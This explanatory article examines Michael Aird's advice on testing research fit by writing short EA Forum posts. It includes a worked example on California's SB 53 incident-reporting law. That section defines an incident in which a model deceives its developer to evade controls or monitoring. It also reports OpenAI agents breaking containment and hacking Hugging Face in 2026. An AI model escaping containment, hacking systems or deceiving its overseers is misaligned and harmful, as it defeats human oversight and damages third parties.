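# Michael Aird's advice on testing research fit through low-cost writing on the EA Forum

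## What the 2021 post says and where it came from

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some of its members do research for a living, such as comparing charities, estimating the risk of nuclear war, or working on AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence. Others would like to do such research but do not know whether they would be good at it. In posts from 2021 and 2022, Michael Aird, then a researcher, advised them to find out on a small scale by picking a question, writing something short, showing the draft to a few people, publishing it, and learning from what happens. *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum*, the central post, is a list of links and notes from March 2021.

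The Forum in the title is the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site, where anyone can post, comment and vote. Readers' votes give every post and comment a score called karma. According to the EA Forum's own entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*, the site opened in 2014 with material from an older group blog and relaunched in 2018 with new software and a dedicated team. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, pays for it. Aird wrote while the site was growing; Ben West announced in November 2021 that engagement had doubled within a year. In the farewell post *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng (2026), who had been running the site, put its staffing at a little over one and a half full-time jobs in 2026, down from about five before the cuts of 2025.

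Testing fit means doing a small amount of a kind of work to learn whether one is good at it and likes it. The 2021 list uses the phrase in its title but doesn't define it. Aird defined it two months later in *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum* (2021), where he wrote that people could test their fit for research or writing in general, for research in the style that EA readers expect, or for research on one particular topic. For example, a politics student curious about AI governance might spend a weekend summarising a single regulation, and could find that they like research but are bored by regulation. Aird named four things a writer can learn from: the writing itself, comments on drafts, comments on the published post, and any other feedback the writer arranges, such as a link for anonymous remarks or a survey of readers.

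### Aird and Rethink Priorities

Aird was a teacher and a stand-up comedian before he became a researcher, according to *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. He then held research posts at Convergence Analysis, the Center on Long-Term Risk and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. All three did longtermist work, which starts from the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. He next joined Rethink Priorities, where he studied nuclear risk before co-leading its AI Governance and Strategy team.

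Rethink Priorities calls itself a "think-and-do tank". It studies animal welfare, global health, artificial intelligence and other causes, and looks for neglected ways to make progress on them. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded it in 2018, and by the time Davis became its only chief executive, it reported that it had grown from two people to more than 60. It was the sort of employer that readers of Aird's list had in mind. Aird later became involved in its hiring and wrote to AI governance candidates it had turned down.

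In 2023 the AI team became a separate think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), according to the tax filing reproduced on Impala's *Rethink Priorities* page. Aird's time as co-director ended in November 2023, according to the IAPS page *Michael Aird*. He moved to RAND, the American policy research organisation, and became an associate director of its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. He is now AI Program Director at Longview Philanthropy, where he leads the grantmaking on AI, and sits on the board of MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. The current staff and board pages of Longview Philanthropy and MATS list both roles. He is also an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to its 2026 *Team* page.

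Aird now helps decide which AI projects get funding and helps oversee a programme of the kind he was telling newcomers to apply to. He did not hold these roles when he wrote the list in 2021. His Forum profile, under the name MichaelA, still lists at most five years of working experience, even though it dates from his later, more senior period at Rethink Priorities. It also shows 12,344 karma and almost 2,500 comments. Few people can have posted on the Forum as much as Aird, which is a reason to value his practical tips but also to wonder how far his experience applies to someone who posts only a couple of times.

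### From conference calls to a public list

Aird had held calls with more than 30 people, mostly around EA conferences, who wanted to test their fit for research, write on the Forum, or get up to speed on some part of effective altruism. Many of them needed the same links, so he collected these in a Google Doc that he could send round. Many recipients told him it was useful, and he published it on the Forum on 27 March 2021. The next day he cross-posted it to LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often write about rationality and AI.

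The post takes this form because Aird was giving people things to read after a conversation in which he had presumably explained his reasons aloud. When he wrote it up, he kept the links and left out most of what he had said. He kept editing the post after publication, for example by adding a programme and removing a duplicate.

Aird starts with writing and the Forum. He links to two talks by Aaron Gertler, who then worked on the Forum for the Centre for Effective Altruism, including one titled "Why you (yes, you) should post on the EA Forum". He also lists Gertler's offer to read people's drafts. Gertler (2019), in *Feedback available for EA Forum drafts (suspended)*, had promised Forum users free comments as part of his job. He withdrew the offer when he left the centre in December 2021 and recommended a volunteer editing group instead.

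Aird then suggests that a newcomer could review a book, take up a question from one of the lists further down the post, or try to find all the mistakes in an influential paper or blog post, an idea from another Forum user, Linch. Aird also links to *Suggestion* (2020), his earlier plea for more summaries and collections, in which he argues that making a collection takes little extra work when one is already reading about a topic.

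Aird writes that people worry their idea for a post misses an obvious insight or repeats work they haven't seen. He thinks this matters mainly because they might have been able to learn the same thing faster than by slowly crafting a post. If a rough version takes little time, the writer can just write it. Otherwise, the writer can ask around or publish a short question post outlining the idea and asking for relevant reading.

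The part on research ideas has four links. One leads to research questions sorted by academic discipline, from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The other three lead to Aird's own work: a central directory of open research questions, a map of "crucial questions for longtermists", and a set of history topics, which he marks as "somewhat less noteworthy" than the rest. When a reader proposed another collection of questions in the comments, Aird answered that he knew of many and wanted to list only those that especially deserved a newcomer's attention. He included the 80,000 Hours collection because it sampled many fields, and his crucial questions because they covered the whole of longtermism in a structured way. He was less sure about the history topics, so he added the label, and he moved another of his documents out of the list.

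The third part is the longest and the most closely related to testing fit. Aird lists about a dozen research training programmes (fellowships and internships in which newcomers do research under a mentor) in alphabetical order "to avoid picking favourites". They include summer fellowships at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and an internship at Rethink Priorities. The most relevant to AI governance is the Governance of AI Fellowship, which the Future of Humanity Institute ran at the time. It is the only programme on the list with AI governance in its name, though several of the others took people working on AI. Aird later made a similar recommendation to the AI governance candidates whom Rethink Priorities had turned down, giving GovAI's fellowships as an example of a role that might suit those who had got far in the process.

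After the programmes, Aird lists other ways to test fit. One is a graduate degree, ideally under an excellent researcher who either works on high-priority topics or will let the student do so. Another is offering to assist someone who is doing great work, sometimes remotely. Aird also lists sources of grants, including the Long-Term Future Fund, for people who want to fund their own time. This part has no separate entry for independent writing on the Forum, so readers have to piece that option together from the first two parts, one on where and how to write and the other on what to write about.

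To help readers get up to speed, Aird recommends *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, and lists of podcasts, audiobooks and online courses. He also suggests using the Forum's topic pages to find useful posts and authors to talk to. He had started making flashcards with Anki, a program that schedules their review, and thought others should consider it.

The last part, on careers in general, includes a planning template from 80,000 Hours and a remark that Aird singles out as key advice. He writes that people apply to too few things, both ambitious and safe. The remark takes up a couple of lines in the 2021 post, but by 2022 he had moved it to the top of his advice, ahead of independent writing.

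### Where the argument is

The Forum estimates that the list takes five minutes to read and *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum* takes fourteen. The extra length is mostly argument. In the body of the list, Aird does not explain why a Forum post would show anything about a person's ability to do research. He also gives no figure for how long a first attempt should take and does not say what result should discourage someone. Anyone who wants to judge the advice has to read the companion posts.

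The most important of these is the *Reasons* post of 23 May 2021, which gives six reasons for posting and six against, ordered roughly by how much weight they should typically carry. The first reason for posting is testing fit, and the first against is opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same time. *Reasons* refers readers to the March list for ways to write something useful with relatively little time and effort. Another set of posts from May 2021, "Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline", addresses the same problem from the perspective of the funders and organisations that need researchers. "Some readings & notes on how to do high-quality, efficient research" followed in November 2021. In 2022 Aird published "Don't think, just apply! (usually)", co-written with Akash, and a new list of recommended resources.

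### Disclaimers, reception and the 2022 notice

Aird warned that not every link would suit every reader. He said the list was most relevant to people who wanted research roles, jobs at explicitly EA organisations, or longtermist work, because those were the things he knew best. He added that many important roles lie outside research and outside EA organisations, and that he was happy for others to prioritise different causes. The list mentioned organisations that had employed him, so he stated that the opinions were his own.

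Aird conceded in the comments that his own writing had "perhaps undue prominence", because the list grew out of notes he used to share with people. The concession is fair, since three of the four links to research ideas lead to his own posts. A newcomer who relies on the list therefore gets one well-read person's view of what needs research. This does little harm to someone who only wants a topic to practise on, but it would matter more to a reader who took the links as a survey of the field's priorities.

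The list has 98 karma and ten comments in the EA Forum's *Research methods* index. *Reasons for and against posting*, which has far more thought in it, has 32 karma. Readers evidently liked having the links in one place, but karma doesn't measure how many voters went on to write anything. The comments are friendly and mostly practical. People suggested newer summer programmes, a directory of Facebook groups, a board of internships, and an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. Aird added the last of these, noting that he knew too little about it to endorse it personally. Wildeford supported writing for the Forum as preparation for jobs like those at Rethink Priorities. Aird also posted, in a comment, a section he had cut about what posting had done for his own career. No one in the thread disputed the advice or reported having followed it.

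Seven later Forum posts and ten comments link to the list, and Aird wrote most of them. He gave the list to people who asked, as he had done with the Google Doc. He also included it in the email to the unsuccessful Rethink Priorities candidates, which he made public as *Some resources I think might be useful to the kinds of people*. He drew on that email for *Interested in EA/longtermist research careers?*, a shorter, ranked list published in June 2022, when he said he had advised more than 200 people since 2020.

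In a notice now at the top of the 2021 list, Aird directs readers to the 2022 one first, calling it "a better starting point than this older post", and says the older list might still be useful afterwards. He told readers there was no longer any reason to read the published email. In the 2022 list, he describes the 2021 one as "more thorough, less prioritized, less up to date", and suggests that people open it, if at all, only after considering all the other general resources and career advice he recommends in the 2022 list.

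## How to run the test: choosing a question, drafting, getting feedback and posting

Aird's posts from 2020 and 2021 cover what to write, how to limit the effort, where to get comments and when not to publish, but he never arranged this advice into a procedure. Readers have to work out the order themselves, set a limit on their hours, and decide which results would be good or bad signs. One workable sequence is to choose a small task, check quickly whether someone has done it, write down those signs, draft, ask a few people for comments, revise, decide whether to publish, and then review the results.

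### Choosing a task

Aird suggests open questions, book reviews, error hunts, summaries and collections. These exercise different abilities, though he doesn't sort them that way. Making a collection is mostly practice in finding and sorting sources. Writing a summary requires understanding something well enough to explain it. Hunting for errors takes judgement, and a beginner may not be able to tell a mistake from an unfamiliar assumption.

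Answering a question from one of the open lists comes closest to the work of a research job, but many of those questions would take a professional months, so a newcomer has to cut one down. For example, "How should governments find out about AI accidents?" could occupy a whole team, but a newcomer could narrow it to "What must a company report under one Californian law?", which might take a couple of weekends. Hobbhahn, an AI researcher who wrote tips for new bloggers in 2022, recommends covering only one question per post and saving any second question for another.

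Posting as MichaelA in March 2020, Aird argued that effective altruism was so young that many useful ideas existed only in conversation or in scattered fragments. People used one term in several senses, or several terms for one thing, and sometimes redid work they couldn't find. Summaries and collections help with these problems. He wrote that summaries can take real effort, so he had started posting collections as an easier alternative. When he wanted a definition of "global catastrophic risk" for a post, he found several in circulation and published them together. He also collected all the quotations he could find on the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible, partly to show how little anyone had written about it. He wouldn't have made a collection on a well-covered topic, because readers can take the references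 from a recent paper.

A commenter on that post also suggested writing short literature reviews. The commenter guessed that people sometimes spend 10 to 40 hours reading about a topic for a decision of their own, and that writing up the notes takes little longer. The drawback is that a literature review can make its writer look more confident than the reading justifies. Aird liked the idea, especially for topics that no one outside effective altruism had reviewed. He thought that where a good review already existed, a link to it with a few key points might provide much of the benefit.

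### Keeping the cost down

The post that takes the least work is one the writer has mostly written already. In May 2021 Aird observed that many people in effective altruism had university assignments or blog posts that might interest Forum readers, and he wanted more people to share them. Sharing old work is a weaker test than writing something new, since the writer already knows how the essay went. But it brings comments from a new audience, and cutting a thesis chapter to 1,000 words for strangers is useful practice. The Forum publishes everything under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse it, so someone who has signed away the rights to a paper should post a link instead.

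Aird suggested in *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum* that posting a rough version of new work, or a question post, saves time. Thoughts too rough for a full post can go in the Forum's "quick takes", which stay off the main list on its homepage.

Repeating someone else's work mainly wastes the writer's time, as Aird argues. If someone spends three hours on a rough note and then finds a better one that would have taught them the same thing in an hour, they have lost two hours. If they had polished the note for a month, they would have lost far more. The loss is smaller for a person testing their fit, because they can compare the two pieces and see what they missed. It therefore makes sense to limit the first search to about an hour and compare properly after drafting.

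### Getting comments

In May 2021, Aird named four sources of feedback. He had learned a lot from the process of writing and from a survey he ran about his work, but less than he might have guessed from comments on published posts. He thought he should have more often asked people who knew more about his topics to review his drafts. This is one prolific writer's experience, but it probably applies to others too, because a public commenter often picks one point and moves on, while a reviewer goes through the whole draft while the writer can still change it.

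Most of the effort should therefore go into getting comments on the draft. Two readers are probably enough for a first attempt, ideally one who knows the topic and one who doesn't. Gertler's instructions for his old feedback service are still a good template. He asked people to send a document he could comment on, give a deadline, and say what feedback they wanted, such as whether the post was too obvious or whether two particular paragraphs worked. He wanted a deadline even when there was no rush, so that he could add it to his task list. Hobbhahn felt like a nuisance when he sent his own posts to people but was happy to receive theirs, and everyone he asked felt the same. He also advises leaving at least a day between revisions, because bad passages are easier to cut after a break.

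Finding a reader may be harder now than it was in 2021. Gertler's feedback service has ended. Of the first 70 people he helped, 39 answered his survey, and they rated his feedback 8.3 out of 10 on average. The volunteer group he recommended, EA Editing and Review on Facebook, still exists. Arepo, a Forum user, found it not very active but thought a draft posted there might still reach many people. Others replied that the Forum's editor had a button for requesting feedback from the Forum team, and that EA Anywhere, an online group, had a Slack channel for writers. Those replies date from after the Forum's peak in November 2022, and the team has since shrunk, so newcomers can't count on the button. More recently, the organiser of Draft Amnesty Week, a roughly yearly event for publishing unfinished work, invited people to send in drafts for feedback before the week of 23 February 2026. For the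 rest of the year, the dependable method is to write to someone who has published on the topic.

### The Forum's rules on AI-written text

An AI model can comment on a draft at any hour. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) recommends asking one for feedback, as well as using it to correct grammar or find statistics that the writer then checks. The policy also accepts posts written jointly with a model if they turn out well, but discourages giving a model some bullet points and posting the result unedited. If such a post is bad, moderators will move it from the Frontpage, the Forum's main page, to the author's personal blog.

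The first version of the policy, dated 7 May 2026, required writers to disclose AI-written text. Some disclosed uses that didn't need disclosing, while others played down how much a model had written. Since 3 July the site has scanned new posts with Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and labelled those it finds to be partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Tremlett and Francis expect some posts with a little AI text to go unlabelled. Writers can see the label before posting by saving the post as a draft and waiting a few seconds, and can dispute it with the moderators. Comments and quick takes aren't labelled, but the moderators would like people to disclose AI writing there too.

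The Forum's labels concern who wrote the words, so a post would get no label if someone let a model find the sources, work out the argument and plan the structure, then typed every sentence by hand. That person would learn very little about their own ability, because a test of fit depends more on who did the thinking. For the test, it makes sense to use a stricter rule than the Forum's, under which the writer reads the sources and writes the first full draft alone, and only then asks a model what is wrong with it.

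### Deciding whether to publish

The writer can stop once the draft is revised. Aird learned a lot before publication and less than expected afterwards, which suggests that a writer can learn much of what the test can show from an unpublished draft with two sets of comments. Publishing adds more readers and a public sample of work. Aird's May 2021 post gives six reasons not to publish, but he thought people often give such reasons too much weight.

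Aird believed that opportunity cost was the most common good reason not to post. He countered that many posts take little time, though he granted that quicker posts usually bring smaller benefits. At this stage the writer has already spent most of the hours, so posting takes only another hour or two of formatting and replying.

The post might also be useless to readers, or even harmful, if it is obvious, irrelevant, unclear or false, or if it distracts them from something better. Aird accepted that this happens and that some people should worry about it more. But he thought excessive worry was more common, and he took reading his post as some evidence that a person was prone to it. He also relied on the Forum to limit the harm: weak posts get fewer votes and drop off the front page, commenters point out flaws, and tags and search help people find better material. These safeguards should work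 well for a dull post but are less reliable for a confident mistake about a statute that few voters have read, so a factual post needs a knowledgeable reviewer before it goes up.

Aird is more cautious about information hazards, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Even drawing attention to facts that are already public can do harm. He had withheld several pieces of his own for this reason and thought a few posts by others perhaps shouldn't have been published. He also thought some people worry too much in particular cases. He gave no rule for deciding, but suggested that anyone in doubt read about information hazards and the "unilateralist's curse", which is that when many people could each publish something alone, the one who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to do it. A beginner in doubt should ask someone experienced in private,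 since asking in public might spread the information.

Aird advised people who might want jobs at explicitly EA organisations, and who tend to write many quick posts, to give at least a little thought to their reputation. He counted himself among them and had seen signs that the habit had hurt him slightly. He added that a damaged reputation can be good for the world, and perhaps for the writer, if it accurately reflects a poor fit. That is fair in principle, but one hurried post is weak evidence of poor fit and readers may remember it anyway, so one careful post is less risky for a writer's reputation than five hasty ones.

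Aird noted that unpleasant experiences after posting might weaken someone's involvement in effective altruism, but he suggested no remedy. He ranked fear last among the reasons not to post by how much each should count, although he suspected it was one of the strongest in practice. He sympathised with people who felt it, but thought it held them back unnecessarily and that they should try to reduce it or push through. Hobbhahn found that most of his early worries were wrong, partly because few people read a first post and those who do tend to be forgiving.

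Writers who are nervous about posting on the Forum can untick a box to keep a post off the Frontpage. They can also copy a notice from the page for *Draft Amnesty (2026)* that a draft may be unpolished and not fully fact-checked. Its optional wordings range from asking only for comments that develop the ideas to inviting any criticism.

### A 15-hour example

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A newcomer to AI governance could ask whether someone has to get hurt before a company must report. The question is narrow and the text of the law is public. The hours below are illustrative and cover the writer's own time, not the days spent waiting for comments.

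| Step | Hours | Origin of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Search for existing posts and narrow the question | 1 | Aird (2021) suggests asking around; the time limit is a reconstruction |
| Write down a guess at the answer, and the good and bad signs | 0.5 | Reconstruction |
| Read the law, then two or three commentaries | 4 | Reconstruction |
| Write a rough draft | 4 | Aird (2021) |
| Ask two people for comments and study their replies | 1 | Aird (2021); the number of people is a reconstruction |
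| Revise after at least a day's break | 2.5 | Hobbhahn |
| Go through the six reasons and post, or decide not to | 1 | Aird (2021) |
| Answer comments and compare the result with the signs | 1 | Reconstruction |

The search would turn up *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary that covers much more of the law, including the 15-day deadline for reports. The writer can link to it for the rest and spend the time on the definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, has four kinds of critical safety incident:

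1. Someone without authorisation gets into, changes or copies out a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

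A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

So the answer to the writer's question is "usually, but not always". The first and third kinds require a death or an injury, the second requires some sort of harm, and the fourth requires no harm at all. Stealing a leading model's weights would not count if no harm followed. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

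Reading the law before the commentaries helps a writer notice gaps in them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a law firm's summary, defines the term with only the first three kinds, so a writer who relied on it would conclude that harm is always necessary. It also mentions the 15-day duty only for large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million), while the law applies it to all frontier developers. These gaps could be the start of an error-checking post.

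A real case would make the post more useful. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said this did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The first three kinds are easy to rule out if no one was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is harder, because it depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI outside a test meant to bring out deception. A first post can leave that question open and say which facts would settle it.

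The writer should also date the post, because the rules may change. After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), California faces choices as it puts the law into practice, including how to sort incident information. Their paper, *Trust but Verify*, also notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Comparing the three states could make a good second post, but it would take more time than these 15 hours allow.

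The writer should write down the signs of good and bad fit before starting to read, because almost any result can look encouraging afterwards. It would be a good sign if the writer could explain the four kinds from memory, had spotted something that a published summary left out, and wanted to look at New York next. It would also be good if a knowledgeable reviewer corrected details but agreed with the main claim. It would be a bad sign if the draft followed someone else's summary paragraph by paragraph, if the writer kept putting off the reading, or if the work had taken 30 hours with no end in sight. Getting no response after posting would mean little, because few people read a first post. Boredom is harder to interpret. A writer who disliked the statute but enjoyed checking the law firm's summary against it may dislike legal texts rather than research, and could find out by spending another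 15 hours on a different subject.

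## What a piece of writing shows about fit, to its author and to employers

Someone who has spent 15 hours on a post about SB 53 knows which parts dragged, what the reviewer had to correct, and whether they found the gap in the law firm's summary by careful reading or by luck. An employer sees perhaps a thousand words and a name, so the author learns more from the post than the employer does. Aird listed testing fit and signalling good things about oneself as separate reasons in *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum*, where signalling ranks three places lower.

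### What employers said and did

Peter Wildeford, the co-founder of Rethink Priorities, backed the advice in a July 2021 comment on *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum*. He said applicants to organisations like his should read and write independent research for the Forum and get feedback on it, and called this one of the best things they could do to improve their odds of becoming successful researchers. He also described becoming a top forecaster on a prediction site as "another underrated way to acquire a credible and relevant credential". The word "another" suggests that he saw Forum writing as a credential as well as practice.

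Aird's email to the unsuccessful AI governance candidates, published as *Some resources I think might be useful to the kinds of people*, has almost the same sentence. The candidates must have received it by 3 January 2022, when Aird seems to have posted it on the Forum. In the email, "one of the best things" becomes "one thing", and the purpose becomes to "test, improve, and demonstrate" fit. The wording is so close that the comment and the email are best counted as one opinion from one organisation. Neither gives the number of people hired by Rethink Priorities who had written for the Forum, or shows whether they did better in the job.

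Aird thought that work tests, the sample tasks that employers set applicants and grade, had counted for more than his Forum posts in hirers' decisions about him. By May 2021 he had applied for about 20 roles at EA organisations, and he often sent posts as writing samples. An organisation accepted a post in place of a work test only once.

He still believed that posting might have helped his career. Several times, people who had read his posts were involved in selection processes where he was invited to apply, came close to an offer, or received one. Some of the invitations were for unadvertised rounds. But he admitted he couldn't tell what would have happened otherwise. The same people might have heard of his work some other way, and he would have applied to the public rounds without an invitation.

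This record may mean that employers noticed Aird through his posts but hired him because of how he did on tests. A newcomer with a single post can't count on being noticed, because the person hiring probably hasn't read it. They can still attach it to an application. Aird thought a Forum post had an advantage with organisations close to effective altruism, since it can show the kind of reasoning they look for. For other employers, he thought a university assignment would often do about as well. He also expected posts to help mainly with research roles and research funding.

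Around August 2020, Aird wrote a section on the wider benefits of writing, which he later cut from the 2021 list. In it, he said that writing had improved his thinking and his network and made him better known, although he wasn't sure how much being known mattered. People cited his posts, most often his database of existential risk estimates. At least two citations were in potentially important reports outside the Forum, including one by Founders Pledge, which also asked him to review its report. Some of his writing was independent, but some was part of his job at Convergence Analysis, so his experience overstates what someone could expect from writing only at weekends.

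### What Aird's readers told him

Aird also tried to find out whether his writing was any good. In *Please take a survey on the quality/impact of things I’ve written*, Aird (2020) explained that clear feedback is hard to get in research, especially on abstract questions about the long-run future, where researchers have no equivalent of a teacher's test scores. Most of the feedback he had came from people who had contacted him under their own names, and he expected it to be too positive. He therefore asked readers to fill in an anonymous form and wrote down his predictions of the results.

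In September 2020, Aird summarised the first 21 responses. Nine people described an effect on their beliefs, mostly a small one. Five described an effect on their decisions or plans, and for one of them his writing had contributed to work that Aird considered quite valuable. Several told him to be more concise, use summaries more consistently or make the point of a post clearer. Readers found his summaries and collections very useful, but some said his original research wasn't very impressive.

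This puzzled Aird, because his original research, or the aptitude it showed, seemed to have helped him get selected for jobs and grants, while he had no sign that his summaries and collections had helped. A commenter suggested, as a partial explanation, that most original research has a much narrower audience than a summary, so fewer readers will find it useful. Aird accepted the general point but suspected that people outside that audience would more often stay silent or call the work irrelevant than call it unimpressive.

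The responses came from 21 people who chose to answer, and Aird treated them as weak evidence. They made him slightly more confident about pursuing research instead of moving to operations or the civil service. For a newcomer, the mismatch is the most useful result. Someone who publishes a well-liked collection of links has shown they can help readers, but may have shown very little of what a research employer looks for. Someone who wants a research job should use at least one of their first few posts to answer a question.

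### Rose Hadshar's three-month trial

Rose Hadshar found it hard to answer a question. At the end of 2021 she decided to test her fit for research, and she wrote about the experience in 2022, after Aird had commented on the ideas. Her trial was much larger than a Forum post. She had a three-month part-time contract to study the history of social movements, with a mentor at a different organisation. She already had a master's degree in literary history, some policy research experience, and a few years in research management at the Future of Humanity Institute, but no technical or quantitative background.

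The work included background reading, some review of existing writing by people in effective altruism, a list of research questions, and rough numerical estimates, such as the rate of terrorist attacks by different groups. She concluded that she could become an "average but not great" researcher in the areas that interested her and in which she was competent. She called this conclusion tentative and mild, and thought such a trial rarely gives a clear answer because many other things affect how it goes.

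She spent about a week of the three months stuck. She had started with her own ideas, read a lot and refined her questions, but they still needed work, and she came to feel that all of them were useless. When a task was harder than expected, she would switch to another, then worry that the new one wasn't worth doing. Then her mentor, Damon Binder, told her that answering a particular question would help his own research, and asked her to work on it for a while. The work immediately became easier and more useful. She later wished she had tried harder at the start to find a mentor with a question they cared about, and had set clearer goals.

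If she had been working alone and had stopped during that week, she might well have decided that she wasn't suited to research. Her work improved because the question changed. A newcomer writing an independent post has no one to give them a better question, so getting stuck is poor evidence about their ability until they have tried a different one. The simplest remedy is to ask a working researcher for a small question whose answer the researcher would use.

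A research assistant whom Aird interviewed had a similar experience. According to a May 2021 entry in *MichaelA's Quick takes* (2019), Aird's running thread of shorter notes, the assistant had learned more from the role than they would have from a PhD, mainly because feedback came quickly. The senior researcher needed the assistant's work for the next step, so had a strong reason to point out its flaws. Reviewers of a Forum draft are usually doing a favour and lose nothing if they miss a mistake.

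Hadshar also found the project harder than her degrees. At university she had mostly responded to other people's writing, and the existing arguments gave her a framework. On the project she often had to start from the world and build the framework herself. A summary or literature review is closer to her university work, so someone who chooses these for their first posts could write several good ones without learning whether they can do the harder kind of work.

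Hadshar learned more about her tastes than about her level of ability. She had assumed that thinking with numbers wasn't for her, but when a task required it, she found that she could do it with basic maths and that it was fun. A short test can lead to a discovery like that, but it is much less likely to separate an average researcher from a very good one, given that three months with a mentor gave Hadshar only a mild conclusion about her level.

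### How far one result carries over

A commenter on Hadshar's post said the key point about testing fit was how uncorrelated research skills are. The commenter argued that someone who fails at solo, technical, academic research should try working in a team, as an assistant, from published sources, on a blog, on strategy, or in research management before giving up on research. Hadshar thought she agreed, provided it made sense for the person to be testing their fit for research in the first place.

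The commenter gave an impression without data, and "uncorrelated" is probably too strong, since reading carefully and noticing one's own mistakes help with nearly all of these jobs. But a weak correlation is plausible. Writing an independent post requires choosing the question, working without supervision and writing for strangers. A research assistant may not need to do any of these, so someone who hates independent writing could still be excellent in that job.

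The same reasoning applies to good results, which people are less likely to question. A lively post about one law doesn't show that its author could spend eight months on a dataset or take instructions from a difficult co-author. This may be one reason employers kept giving Aird work tests even though they could already read his posts. With a test, an employer can choose the task and compare applicants on it.

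### Why karma is a poor grade

Forum posts receive a karma score whether or not their authors want one. In a comment on *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum* on 6 June 2021, a user called cole_haus said that skewed incentives were a major drawback of posting. Aird asked whether this meant people would spend too much time on posts or bend their beliefs and arguments to suit the Forum. He thought the first was the bigger problem, though still not a huge one. He added that everyone responds to some incentives, and that the Forum's might be better than those they would otherwise follow.

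On 22 June cole_haus replied that, as a subjective impression, the Forum tended to encourage confidence and simplicity over nuance, reward critiques and a certain kind of "drama" too much, discourage highly technical work, and favour familiar topics. These tendencies are understandable, because technical posts take longer to read and fewer people can judge them, and a reader who can't check a claim may find a confident one more informative than a cautious one. Aird's answer came before this reply, so it doesn't address these particular biases. It also addresses whether to post at all, and even if the Forum's incentives are better than the alternatives, votes could still be a bad measure of research ability.

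A post's karma depends on the size of its audience as well as its quality. Suppose that 30 people open a careful note on a Californian statute and 600 open an argument about a well-known charity. The argument will probably get more votes, even if a smaller share of its readers thought it was good. The author's reputation matters too. Aird noticed that readers in his survey mentioned his recent posts somewhat more often than his older ones, and that upvotes showed roughly the same trend. He thought that his work might be improving, that people might be paying more attention to anything by him, or that they might remember recent things better, and he guessed that all three played a part. Aird couldn't separate these effects even after writing so much, so a newcomer can't expect to do it with one score.

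Votes can also change what a person does next. Aird wrote that he had at times been mildly or moderately "addicted" to the Forum, drawn to post for the upvotes and replies, though he thought the effect on him had mostly been neutral or slightly good. He considered whether posting could mislead people about their fit, but cut the point from the main post because he thought it was a silly worry, arguing that posting should improve anyone's self-knowledge on average. That may be true of drafting, getting comments and publishing taken together, but it doesn't make the vote count reliable. Someone who drops a technical subject because their post on it got four votes has drawn the wrong conclusion.

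Aird listed better measures when he launched his survey, including whether readers found the work well reasoned, whether it gave them an important insight, and whether they changed a belief or a plan because of it. He gave more weight to answers from people with relevant expertise or important decisions to make. A newcomer can ask two reviewers the same questions, and a specific answer from someone who knows the subject is more useful than 50 votes.

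### What AI tools change

Aird gave his advice before ChatGPT, when a clear and well-organised post was fair evidence that its author had put in some work. Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative because less able people find it harder to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to one such signal, the short written proposals that freelancers send with their bids for work on Freelancer.com.

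Their data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the worker had read the job description and responded specifically to it. Proposals almost entirely copied from the same worker's other applications got no credit for being tailored. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, the effect was equivalent to cutting the bid by about $15.

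Galdin and Silbert also had records of how long workers spent on each application. In the early period, workers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals, and hired workers with better proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After the website introduced its own AI writing tool, proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that took longer tended to score lower. In the later period as a whole, the score no longer predicted how well the job would go. The time a worker spent still did, but employers couldn't see it.

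To estimate the effect on hiring, they built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation is an extreme case, and the real market may not have gone that far.

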